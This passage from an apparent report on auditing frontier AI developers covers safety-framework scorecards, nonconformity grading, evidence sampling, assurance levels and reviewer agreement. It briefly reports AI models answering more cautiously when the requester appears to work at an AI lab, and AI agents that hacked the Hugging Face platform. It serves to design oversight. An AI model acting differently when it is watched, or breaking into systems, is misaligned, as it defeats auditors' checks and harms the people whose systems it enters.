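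The exception for similar models has a weakness that no audit criterion can fix. A model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, the developer knows it well enough, and the developer has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The developer can then skip outside testing of a newer model of similar ability, even if no outsider ever tested the older one, and an auditor would have to pass this. Developers of the most capable models will find the exception harder to use, because a new flagship usually scores higher than its predecessor.

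Auditors have to supply so many numbers because the drafters left them out on purpose. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators and told readers not to expect any in the final version. In a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting later urged the Commission's AI Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply. Where no guidance exists, auditors should write down their numbers before they see the evidence. Otherwise, when they learn that an evaluator got eight days, they may be tempted to decide that eight days is enough.

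Auditors should also work from the clause itself, not a summary of it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) assesses models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, against this part of the Code. Its paraphrase excuses a developer that cannot secure evaluators after "reasonable efforts". The Code requires *early* efforts, so a developer that searched hard but only in the last fortnight before release might satisfy the paraphrase without meeting the clause.

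A developer can remove some of the guesswork by adopting stricter wording of its own. In METR's sample framework, for each systemic risk, the developer gives outside evaluators the most capable versions of the model, including its reasoning traces and versions with minimal safeguards. That passage concerns monitoring after release, but the same wording would also settle most arguments about adequate access before release.

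### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

In a study released in December 2025 and later revised, SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, applied this kind of criterion on a much larger scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Because it scored only published frameworks, the study assessed how good the companies' promises were and did not check whether the companies had kept them.

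The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong, and risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures that. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who checks. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

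The researchers assessed twelve companies against 65 criteria, making 780 pairs. For each pair, they recorded a score, the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. The possible scores were 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. Zero means the framework does not mention the subject, 50% means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the ends because the researchers thought that distinguishing no mention from a passing mention took more precision than distinguishing two middling answers.

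One criterion is whether a company has described, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. Meta received 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. xAI received 50% because it gave figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but set no limit for loss of control. Google DeepMind received 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

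| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
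| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best of all peers | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The bottom row describes an imaginary company, which the researchers created by combining the highest scores that any company achieved on each criterion. It scored 54%, three times the median, and this is probably the most useful number in the study. For each part of that 54%, at least one company had already published the promise. A good deal of the shortfall therefore has a cause other than the difficulty of the criteria, which are deliberately aspirational and could include some that nobody can yet meet.

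The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy risk committees and internal auditors from banking. In risk analysis, even the imaginary company reaches only 39%, and the methods may not exist yet. Some of the best promises may also have been easy to make. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading in capability, and such companies may face less pressure to do what they write.

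Several of the lowest scores concern outside scrutiny. Every company scored zero for letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, because none of the twelve frameworks promised this. But G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, scored 90% on external audit for promising an annual audit. Anthropic scored 75% for reviews about once a year, which it limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

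The scores measure written commitments, not practice, so a careful company with a thin document scores below a careless one with a detailed document. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The criteria also give credit for having a process without testing its quality, so a company can earn marks for a capability threshold that is far too high. And the scores go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

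Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. They published their reasoning for every score, so a reader who disagrees can find the exact sentence at issue. SaferAI's ranking differs from other organisations' rankings partly because some of those are also based on research and other documents.

### Why "may consider" scores below "will"

If a framework commits a company to pausing training when a safeguard fails, continuing to train after a failure is evidence of a breach. If the company only "may consider" a pause, it complies whether or not it pauses, so no record or interview could show an auditor a nonconformity. Stelling and colleagues scored such wording lower because frameworks are supposed to let outsiders examine a company's plans before a danger arrives.

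Two companies lost marks for changes they made to their frameworks during the study. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August the wording was "we may notify". An earlier Google DeepMind framework stated that the company *will* update a model's safety case through adversarial testing and revised threat models. In the next version, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring".

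Promises that depend on what competitors do are nearly as hard to audit. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if a rival had built equally dangerous models without equivalent protection. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. An auditor testing either clause needs facts about other companies but has no right to see their records.

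Companies can fairly reply that nobody yet knows which safeguards will work best on future models, and that a firm promise to use the wrong one could do harm. xAI and Google DeepMind may also have kept or improved their practice while loosening the text. Stelling and colleagues accept both points, and on some criteria they give credit for third-party audits, because an auditor can verify what a company does even where it has promised little. The lower scores are still reasonable, because uncertainty about methods is a good reason to leave a method open but hardly explains why a company cannot commit to a step as simple as making a phone call.

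### Grading the failures

Once auditors have assessed each criterion, they must decide how serious each failure is. In certification audits, a nonconformity is usually minor if it is an isolated lapse and major if it casts doubt on whether the whole system works. Several minor nonconformities against the same requirement can add up to a major one. Some schemes add a critical grade for failures that create immediate danger. A company can typically obtain or keep its certificate while it corrects a minor nonconformity, but has to fix a major one first.

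Under the European clause, contacting a candidate on the sixth business day instead of the fifth would be minor, while releasing a flagship model with no outside tests and no search for candidates would be major. Secretly reading an evaluator's prompts should be graded at least major, even if it happened only once, because the developer could use the prompts to train the model to pass, making the results untrustworthy.

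### From findings to one verdict

A weighted average is the simplest way to combine findings. The auditor adds up the weights of the clauses the company met and divides by the total weight. Stelling and colleagues do this with partial scores. Anthropic's four group scores of 26, 21, 41 and 49 average 34.

Averaging scores can hide weakness in one area behind strength in another. xAI and NVIDIA tie at 16% overall, but xAI scored 5% on safeguards and monitoring, while NVIDIA scored 14%. xAI scored zero on measures to prevent model theft.

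A standard might have ten clauses. Nine are ordinary duties, such as keeping minutes and training staff, and the tenth forbids the company to release a dangerous model before the required safeguards work. A company that meets the nine ordinary clauses but breaks the tenth would score 90% with equal weights, which looks excellent. It would fail under a rule that one critical failure fails the whole audit.

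Giving the critical clause a heavier weight doesn't work well. Suppose the pass mark is 60%, the critical clause has a weight of 7, and the other nine have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 16. Company A, which meets every clause except the critical one, scores 9/16, or 56%, and fails, as it should. But Company B, which meets the critical clause and only three of the others, scores 10/16, or 63%, and passes. A weight heavy enough to make the critical clause decisive leaves the other clauses with too little influence. A rule that requires the critical clause *and* a minimum unweighted score on the whole standard fails both companies.

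| Rule | Company A: misses only the critical clause | Company B: meets the critical clause and three others |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, pass mark 60% | 90%, pass | 40%, fail |
| Critical clause weighted 7, pass mark 60% | 56%, fail | 63%, pass |
| Critical clause compulsory, plus 60% under equal weights | Fail | Fail |

One mistaken finding on a compulsory clause can overturn the verdict. Suppose auditors wrongly fail a company on 5 per cent of the clauses it has met, and that these errors are independent. With one compulsory clause, a fully compliant company has a 5 per cent chance of failing the audit. With ten, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The list of compulsory clauses should therefore be short, and auditors should double-check any failure on it. Someone other than the company should draw up the list, because the company could choose clauses that are easy to meet,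 just as it could choose easy controls.

Auditors also need a rule for clauses they could not judge. Homewood and colleagues expect reviewers will sometimes have to report that they lacked the information to decide. If a company meets seven of ten clauses, misses one, and the auditor cannot judge the other two, it scores 88% (7/8) when the undetermined clauses are dropped and 70% when they are counted as failures. Dropping them rewards a company for withholding evidence. It is better to publish the number of undetermined clauses next to the score, and to refuse a pass when one of them is compulsory.

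Few frontier AI laws settle any of this. Under Illinois's test of substantial compliance, one auditor could accept Company A's 90% while another rejects it because of the broken release clause. Illinois does at least require an explanation of each material deviation, so a careful reader of the report could find the broken clause unless the developer has redacted it. In Europe, auditors of large online platforms give formal opinions instead of percentages.

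A verdict also needs a consequence. Homewood and colleagues describe three responses to noncompliance: delay nothing, delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. They include the second option in their most thorough package. It in effect makes the key areas compulsory, and it is easier to defend than delaying a release because meeting minutes are missing.

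### Checkbox auditing

People often complain that audits teach companies to satisfy the checklist and forget its purpose. Precise criteria can have this effect. For example, a developer that knows the auditor will check for 20 business days of testing can give its evaluators exactly 20 days, but with a slow connection and nobody to answer their questions.

Precise criteria at least make some bad conduct fail, so replacing them with vague ones does not solve the problem. An auditor who has to check "adequate time" with no number can tick that box after eight days, and the company can't easily object or be held to it next year.

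Auditors can also combine precise criteria with judgment. For the European clause, an auditor would record whether the evaluators had 20 days, then ask them whether the time and access were enough to find what they were looking for. If they had the 20 days but say they lost two of their four weeks to technical faults, the auditor records a pass and adds a separate finding, with reasons, that the clause did not achieve its purpose. The Code supports this approach, since its terms are meant to be interpreted by purpose. Selecting controls at random also helps, because a company that doesn't know which ones the auditor will test has to keep all of them working.

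The separate finding should never silently change the first one. If auditors could turn a pass into a fail on instinct, companies would not know what to comply with, and a lenient auditor could also turn a fail into a pass. When the report includes both findings, a regulator can tell failures based on a date in a log from those based on the auditor's opinion.

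## Gathering the evidence

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that a filter will flag requests for help with biological weapons, and that staff will review every flag within 24 hours. An auditor has to find out whether the developer has turned this promise into a procedure, whether staff follow it, and whether it stops anyone from getting that help. Each question needs different evidence, because staff may ignore an excellent procedure or follow one that doesn't work.

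### Written down, applied, working

Homewood and colleagues sort the information available to auditors into four kinds. Structural information describes how a company intends to govern itself, and procedural information describes how it puts those intentions into practice. Operational information comes from watching and questioning staff as they work. Technical information comes from the models and the systems that run them.

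| Kind | Examples | What it can show | What it usually misses | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements by managers | The clause is written down and someone is responsible for it | Whether anyone acts on it | Public to medium |
| Procedural | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails, request tickets | A detailed procedure exists, and staff applied it in the recorded cases | Shortcuts and habits that nobody records | Low to medium |
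| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, message threads, walkthroughs | Staff apply the clause in their daily work | Whether the safeguard succeeds technically | Low to high |
| Technical | Test results, system logs, monitoring dashboards, the auditor's own tests | The safeguard works | Whether managers act on the results | High, except for public access to a model |

In the example, a process document that names the person in charge of flags would show that the company has written the promise into its procedures. Tickets that record when each flag arrived and when someone reviewed it would show whether staff met the 24-hour limit. The auditor could also do a walkthrough, following one flag from alert to final decision, and might discover that the employee on duty closes flags without reading them.

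None of this evidence would show whether the filter catches dangerous requests, because a request that gets past the filter never creates a ticket. The records could look perfect even if the filter missed half the dangerous requests. To find out, the auditor has to send the filter dangerous requests, some of them disguised, and count how many get through.

Kinds of information only loosely match kinds of proof. Board minutes count as structural information, for instance, but they can prove that the board applied a clause requiring its approval. Still, an auditor who sees only structural information can say little about practice. Homewood and colleagues' minimalist package uses only structural information, so it barely checks a company's compliance, and they accept that its findings would give limited assurance.

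### Outside tests of a model

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three purposes for which the Forum's member companies use outside testers. For confirmation, the testers check the developer's own tests and conclusions. For robustness, they test the model with their own methods or attack its safeguards as a criminal might. For supplementation, they provide expertise or additional staff for the developer's internal assessment.

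An auditor should ask whether an outside test supplemented the developer's own work or checked it. A virologist who helps a developer design its biological weapons test is supplementing the internal team, and someone else still has to check the result. A developer could truthfully say that outside experts took part even if no outsider questioned its conclusions.

The Forum divides confirmation into three methods with different weaknesses. Outsiders can rerun a test, which may expose a scoring error or show that slightly rewording the prompts changes the result, but rerunning a badly designed test will repeat its misleading result. They can review the test's design and ask, for example, whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology, but this won't catch a bug in the software that ran the quiz. They can also trace the developer's reasoning from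 its results to its decision, looking for errors such as treating a failure to find danger as proof that there is none. The Forum notes that such a review relies on documents, which describe how a safeguard is meant to work and may not match how it works in practice.

Assessors seldom have time to rerun every test. According to the Forum, they usually choose results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Checking results close to a threshold is sensible because a small error there can reverse the decision to release a model. To rerun a test, assessors need a nearly identical version of the model and the exact original prompts, and even then the answers will vary somewhat from run to run.

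A model may also behave differently for an auditor than for the public. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, that kept the tasks the same and varied who appeared to be asking. Models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but auditors should still make some of their test requests look like ordinary use and compare the results with logs of real conversations. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, warns that sampling past conversations doesn't help anticipate new problems.

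### How many records to check

A busy service might produce 2,000 flags a year, more than an auditor can usually read closely, so the auditor checks a random sample of tickets. If staff reviewed 5% of flags late, the chance that *n* random tickets all show on-time reviews is about 0.95ⁿ. For 59 tickets this is just under 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one late review. Twenty tickets would give only a 64% chance. If staff reviewed 1% of flags late, the auditor would need about 300 tickets for the same 95% chance.

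If an auditor checks a random sample of 59 out of 2,000 flags and finds that all were reviewed on time, the rate of late reviews is probably below 5%. That could still mean nearly 100 late reviews. A random sample is also likely to miss a single serious failure. If staff ignored one flag from someone who was planning an attack, the sample would have only a 3% chance of including it.

Auditors should therefore also select the tickets where a failure would matter most, such as the most severe flags and those that arrived during a holiday or a product launch. They should report these tickets separately, because a batch chosen for being suspicious is a poor guide to the overall failure rate. A language model could read all 2,000 tickets, although it would make mistakes of its own.

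Sampling works much worse for rare decisions. Suppose a developer releases twelve models in a year and skips a required test for one of them. An auditor who checks four releases at random has a one-in-three chance of picking the one that skipped the test, and checking eleven raises that only to 92%. The auditor should check all twelve. If that costs too much, the auditor can check the compulsory clauses for every release and sample the rest. The same applies to large training runs, decisions to waive a safeguard, and quarterly threat-model reviews, which produce only four sets of minutes a year.

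Frontier developers make many of their most important safety decisions only a few times a year. An auditor from banking, who is used to drawing small samples from millions of similar transactions, could easily make the mistake of sampling these decisions too.

A sample will also miss anything left off the list it is drawn from, and the company usually compiles that list. An auditor can compare a list of releases with public announcements, but those won't include models the company uses only internally. Deployment logs and records of computing use are a better check. Auditors should expect gaps even from companies that cooperate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, into how agents running on OpenAI's models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigators received a more complete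 set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps.

### Interviews and self-censorship

An engineer can tell an auditor in ten minutes which of a million documents matter. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. He exaggerates, since an auditor can understand some records, such as a ticket with two timestamps, without explanation.

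The best questions are about particular events. People tend to answer yes to "Do you follow the procedure?", but the auditor can compare the answer to "What happened the last time a flag came in at night?" with the ticket.

Employees may withhold or misreport what they know. According to Homewood and colleagues, staff may fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. An honest answer can also create legal trouble for the company, because it may prove that staff knew about a danger and did nothing. Homewood and colleagues also cite a study in which people acted dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward. A rise in the company's value after a successful release could be one such reward.

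A dispute at OpenAI shows how this fear can arise. In autumn 2026 the company fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was committed to working with outside assessors. Whoever is right, employees who read about the dismissals may be more careful about what they tell an auditor.

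Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys, protection for whistleblowers, and clear instructions on what staff may tell reviewers. METR has also asked developers to allow private interviews. The auditor should choose whom to interview and talk to enough people that the report doesn't reveal who said what. Paying bonuses for compliance, which Homewood and colleagues also suggest, could backfire, because a team that loses its bonus over a breach has another reason to hide it.

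Reading internal messages can reveal some of what staff won't tell auditors, but staff who know that auditors read them may move sensitive conversations elsewhere. Auditors who work in the company's offices for months will hear more, but they may also make friends there and find it harder to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that such an arrangement was a recipe for "cultural capture". Rotating the people on site would reduce this risk, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

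### Four levels of assurance

An "independent audit" could mean three weeks of sending questions to a chatbot or several years of inspecting everything a company does. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell the difference. The level describes the audit, not the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

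| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors take on trust | What they could conclude | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; a few interviews | Most of what the company tells them | Standard tests found no dangerous ability, and the policies have no glaring gaps | $300,000 to $600,000 |
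| 2. Moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside key systems; sample logs; incident and decision records; interviews across departments | That the areas they sampled are typical and the company isn't deceiving them | The company's test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure for this model | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | A full view of all models; any process, decision or relevant employee | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | No large training run went undisclosed | Several million dollars a year |
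| 4. Very high | Continuous | Everything in level 3, plus hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | That nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the experts who designed the checks | The company complied, even allowing for determined attempts to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Audits at levels 1 and 2 can catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch fraud. At level 3, auditors should detect most concealment. Level 4 is for situations in which trusting the company at all would be too risky. Brundage and colleagues took the idea for level 4 partly from arms control and suggest it might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

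Level 1 is a poor fit for a compliance review because, according to Brundage and colleagues, it cannot detect gaps between a company's documents and its practice. An auditor at level 1 could confirm that the company has a rule about reviewing flags within 24 hours, but would mostly have to take the company's word that staff follow it. At level 2, the auditor would see records and question the staff who handle flags. Level 2's main weakness is that auditors can miss problems in whatever they did not sample, which could include the one bad release out of twelve.

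In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the peak of current practice. They expected level 2 to become workable by the middle of the year. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible in their view, but might be possible in 2027 if developers and funders invested heavily and soon. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They warned that their cost estimates were very uncertain.

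Access has since widened, at least in places. Reuters reported in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessors in October 2026. But OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors fall short of employee-level access, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

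### Auditors as a security risk

An auditor learns where a company's defences are weak, and thieves could steal the company's secrets from the auditor's notes as well as from the company itself. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The figure isn't specific to auditors, so it is little help in estimating how often they are to blame.

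Attackers have already targeted one AI evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 someone stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a large amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

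Companies and auditors can borrow most safeguards for confidential material from other industries. A company can vet auditors as it vets new employees, give each one only the files they need, and log what they open. It can lend them secured laptops or have them read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Brundage and colleagues also suggest "clean teams", an idea from company mergers in which a few people see the confidential material and stay out of any decision where knowing it would create a conflict of interest.

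Auditors can limit who sees sensitive information inside their own organisation. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely but leaves fewer colleagues to check a finding before METR publishes it.

The auditor's tests need protection from the developer, too. Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of computer hardware, might let an auditor test a model without either party seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models outside normal service.

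### Why developers limit access

Developers have some good reasons for withholding information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Privacy law can protect training data, and export controls may bar foreign auditors from seeing certain files. According to Reuters, AI companies also fear that evaluators will take secrets to a rival. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and forbidding anyone placed at one lab from working at another at the same time.

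The supervision could do more harm than good, because an employee who sits in on an interview will probably silence the interviewee. The ban on working at two labs at once seems more reasonable, although it would shrink an already small pool of experts.

The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary". This is a sensible security rule, but auditors and developers will disagree about what is necessary. Auditors often discover what they need partway through the audit, when one document refers to another, and they can't easily explain why a file matters before they have seen it.

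Evaluators reply that narrow access makes them miss the most important risks. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Like Brundage and colleagues, Apollo wants outsiders to examine the procedures around a model too, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where it uses the model. Apollo has been preparing to do this kind of work and would benefit from it, but its argument is strong because testing a finished model can't show how the company used earlier versions.

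More than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for this, because companies seldom make claims clear enough to verify and there is no settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She argues that the evidence itself should be public, because people can't develop safety standards from judgments they can't examine.

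Cotra's objection is strongest for claims about what a model might do in future. Checking whether a company ran a required test takes no new science, and an auditor can do it in private. But other experts need to see the evidence to judge whether the test proves that a model is safe, because one auditor could easily be wrong. Developers should therefore publish their test methods and results wherever they can, and reserve private access for material that would help an attacker or a competitor.

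When a developer refuses access, Brundage and colleagues want a rapid appeal to an independent mediator. If the developer has no adequate justification, auditors should count the refusal against it (an "adverse inference"). Financial auditors have comparable rules for evidence they can't obtain.

An auditor who needs to be invited back may hesitate to infer that a company is acting in bad faith. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the review's design. A written agreement on access, signed before the work starts, would help, because the auditor could then point to a broken term without accusing the company of bad faith.

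### How findings expire

Suppose the auditor tests the developer's filter in May and finds that it works. In June the developer replaces it with a cheaper one. The finding about the filter no longer describes the product, but the finding that staff reviewed their flags on time from January to May is still true because it concerns the past.

Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about a frontier system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every such conclusion to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings. If a condition changes materially, the conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower status until someone reviews it. Aviation has a similar rule, under which an organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

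There is no agreement on how large a change to an AI model must be to count as material. A low threshold would trigger constant reviews, but a high one would let a company make twenty small changes that add up to a different product. Comparing each new version with the one the auditor last tested, rather than last week's, would at least keep small changes from adding up unnoticed.

How often auditors should look depends on what they are examining. Brundage and colleagues suggest deep reviews once or twice a year for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. An event-triggered review follows an occurrence such as a large training run, a release or a serious incident. For the fastest changes, they propose continuous review, in which software monitors the model's behaviour and settings and raises an alert when they leave the range the auditors approved. The alerts should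 go directly to the auditors, because if only the company receives them, it can choose which ones to pass on.

Staff tend to be more careful when they expect a review, so a yearly review could leave them careless for most of the year. Tying reviews to releases would make staff most careful when the risk is highest. But companies will probably resist this because a bad finding could delay a product. Problems could also grow unnoticed during a long gap between releases. Leaving the timing entirely to the company is worse, because it could call in the auditors only when its records look good.

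Homewood and colleagues recommend a review every twelve months even in their most thorough package, arguing that more frequent reviews may not be worth the cost. That seems about right for governance, but it is too infrequent for technical safeguards, which also need checks triggered by specific events between reviews. Those checks should begin when a company first uses a new model internally, because a model can cause serious harm before its public release.

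## How often reviewers disagree, and why

A company that passes an audit under one team of reviewers might have failed under another. Measuring how often this happens requires two reviewers to assess the same clauses and evidence separately, but organisations seldom pay for the same audit twice. Most evidence therefore comes from similar activities, such as public scorecards and legal exercises.

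### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of clauses on which two reviewers reach the same finding. In this invented audit of 100 clauses, reviewers A and B work separately:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| A fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Reviewers A and B agree on 85 of 100 clauses, but they would often agree by chance because both pass most clauses. If A passed 90% of clauses at random and B passed 85% at random, they would both pass 76.5% of them (0.90 × 0.85) and both fail 1.5% (0.10 × 0.15), so they would agree on 78% without looking at the evidence.

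Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For A and B, kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so A and B achieved about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. The company would notice the problem when it tried to fix its failures, because A lists 10 failed clauses and B lists 15, but only 5 are on both lists.

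Kappa also depends on how many clauses the company meets. If A and B still split on 15 clauses but agreed on 45 passes and 40 fails, they would again agree on 85%, and kappa would be 0.70. A low kappa in the audit of a mostly compliant company therefore doesn't prove that the reviewers were careless. Publishing the whole table is better than publishing only the percentage agreement or only kappa.

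Measuring agreement between reviewers who grade on a scale requires a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With quadratic weights, a split between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as a split between 1 and 2. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does, and works for any number of reviewers.

All these statistics measure only how consistent reviewers are with each other. Two reviewers who trained at the same lenient firm could agree on every clause and both be wrong.

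### Two companies on three scorecards

SaferAI's study of published safety frameworks gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers a wider range of safety practices, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, as Stelling and colleagues report. The matching 20% scores are a coincidence, because a percentage point doesn't mean the same thing on both scorecards. The scorecards disagree about how the two companies compare, since SaferAI rates them about equally and AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind four times Meta's score.

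Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, since other scorecards also count safety research and model cards (developers' descriptions of a model and its tests). Meta does better on frameworks alone because its commitments are more explicit on modelling risks and more detailed on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind uses more optional wording.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a partial check of this explanation, because its panel graded the companies both on their overall practices and on their frameworks alone.

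| Scorecard | What it covers | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Published frameworks | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch | Wider safety practices | 20% | 5% |
| Future of Life Institute, overall | 37 indicators in six areas | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |
| Future of Life Institute, frameworks only | Four indicators | C | C− |

The companies are 0.69 of a grade point apart overall, but only one step (about 0.3 of a point) apart on frameworks alone. Scope therefore seems to explain more than half of the gap on this scorecard, and could well explain much of the gap between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch.

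Different criteria don't explain every disagreement. The Institute's four framework indicators have almost the same names as SaferAI's four groups of criteria, yet the Institute rates Google DeepMind slightly above Meta and SaferAI does the reverse. One possible reason is that the Institute collected evidence until June 2026, after both companies had updated their frameworks.

Rankings can also depend on how a scorecard weights its groups of criteria. In SaferAI's scores, Google DeepMind leads Meta by 27% to 20% on safeguards and monitoring but trails it in the other three groups. If safeguards and monitoring counted for a third of the total instead of a quarter, and the other groups shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would move just ahead of Meta. The two companies are therefore best treated as tied on SaferAI's scorecard.

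Neither organisation has published the data needed to calculate kappa. The Institute averages seven experts' grades and keeps the individual grades confidential. At SaferAI, the two initial scorers worked on different groups of criteria, and the team then revised the scores until few disagreements remained. The revisions probably improved the scores, but no criterion received two independent scores to compare.

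### A second look at New York's employers

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates or staff seeking promotion. Each employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement.

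The department had examined the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

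If the 17 problems belonged to 17 different companies, including the one the city had flagged, the two reviews would have agreed on 16 companies out of 32. Kappa would be about 0.06, barely better than chance. It would be higher if several problems belonged to one company.

Both teams had the same published audits, so the companies' secrecy can't explain a difference this large. The Comptroller blamed the department's procedure, because the department's reviewers had not used their own formal enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. That seems a likely cause, since a reviewer without technical help could easily check that a company had posted a bias audit but miss a flaw in the audit's calculations.

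But the Comptroller's 17 findings are still only potential violations. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and pointed to its limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate all the potential violations fully. Without that investigation, we can't tell how many were real violations that the city missed and how many were mistakes by the Comptroller's staff.

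### Lawyers and language models judge the AI Act

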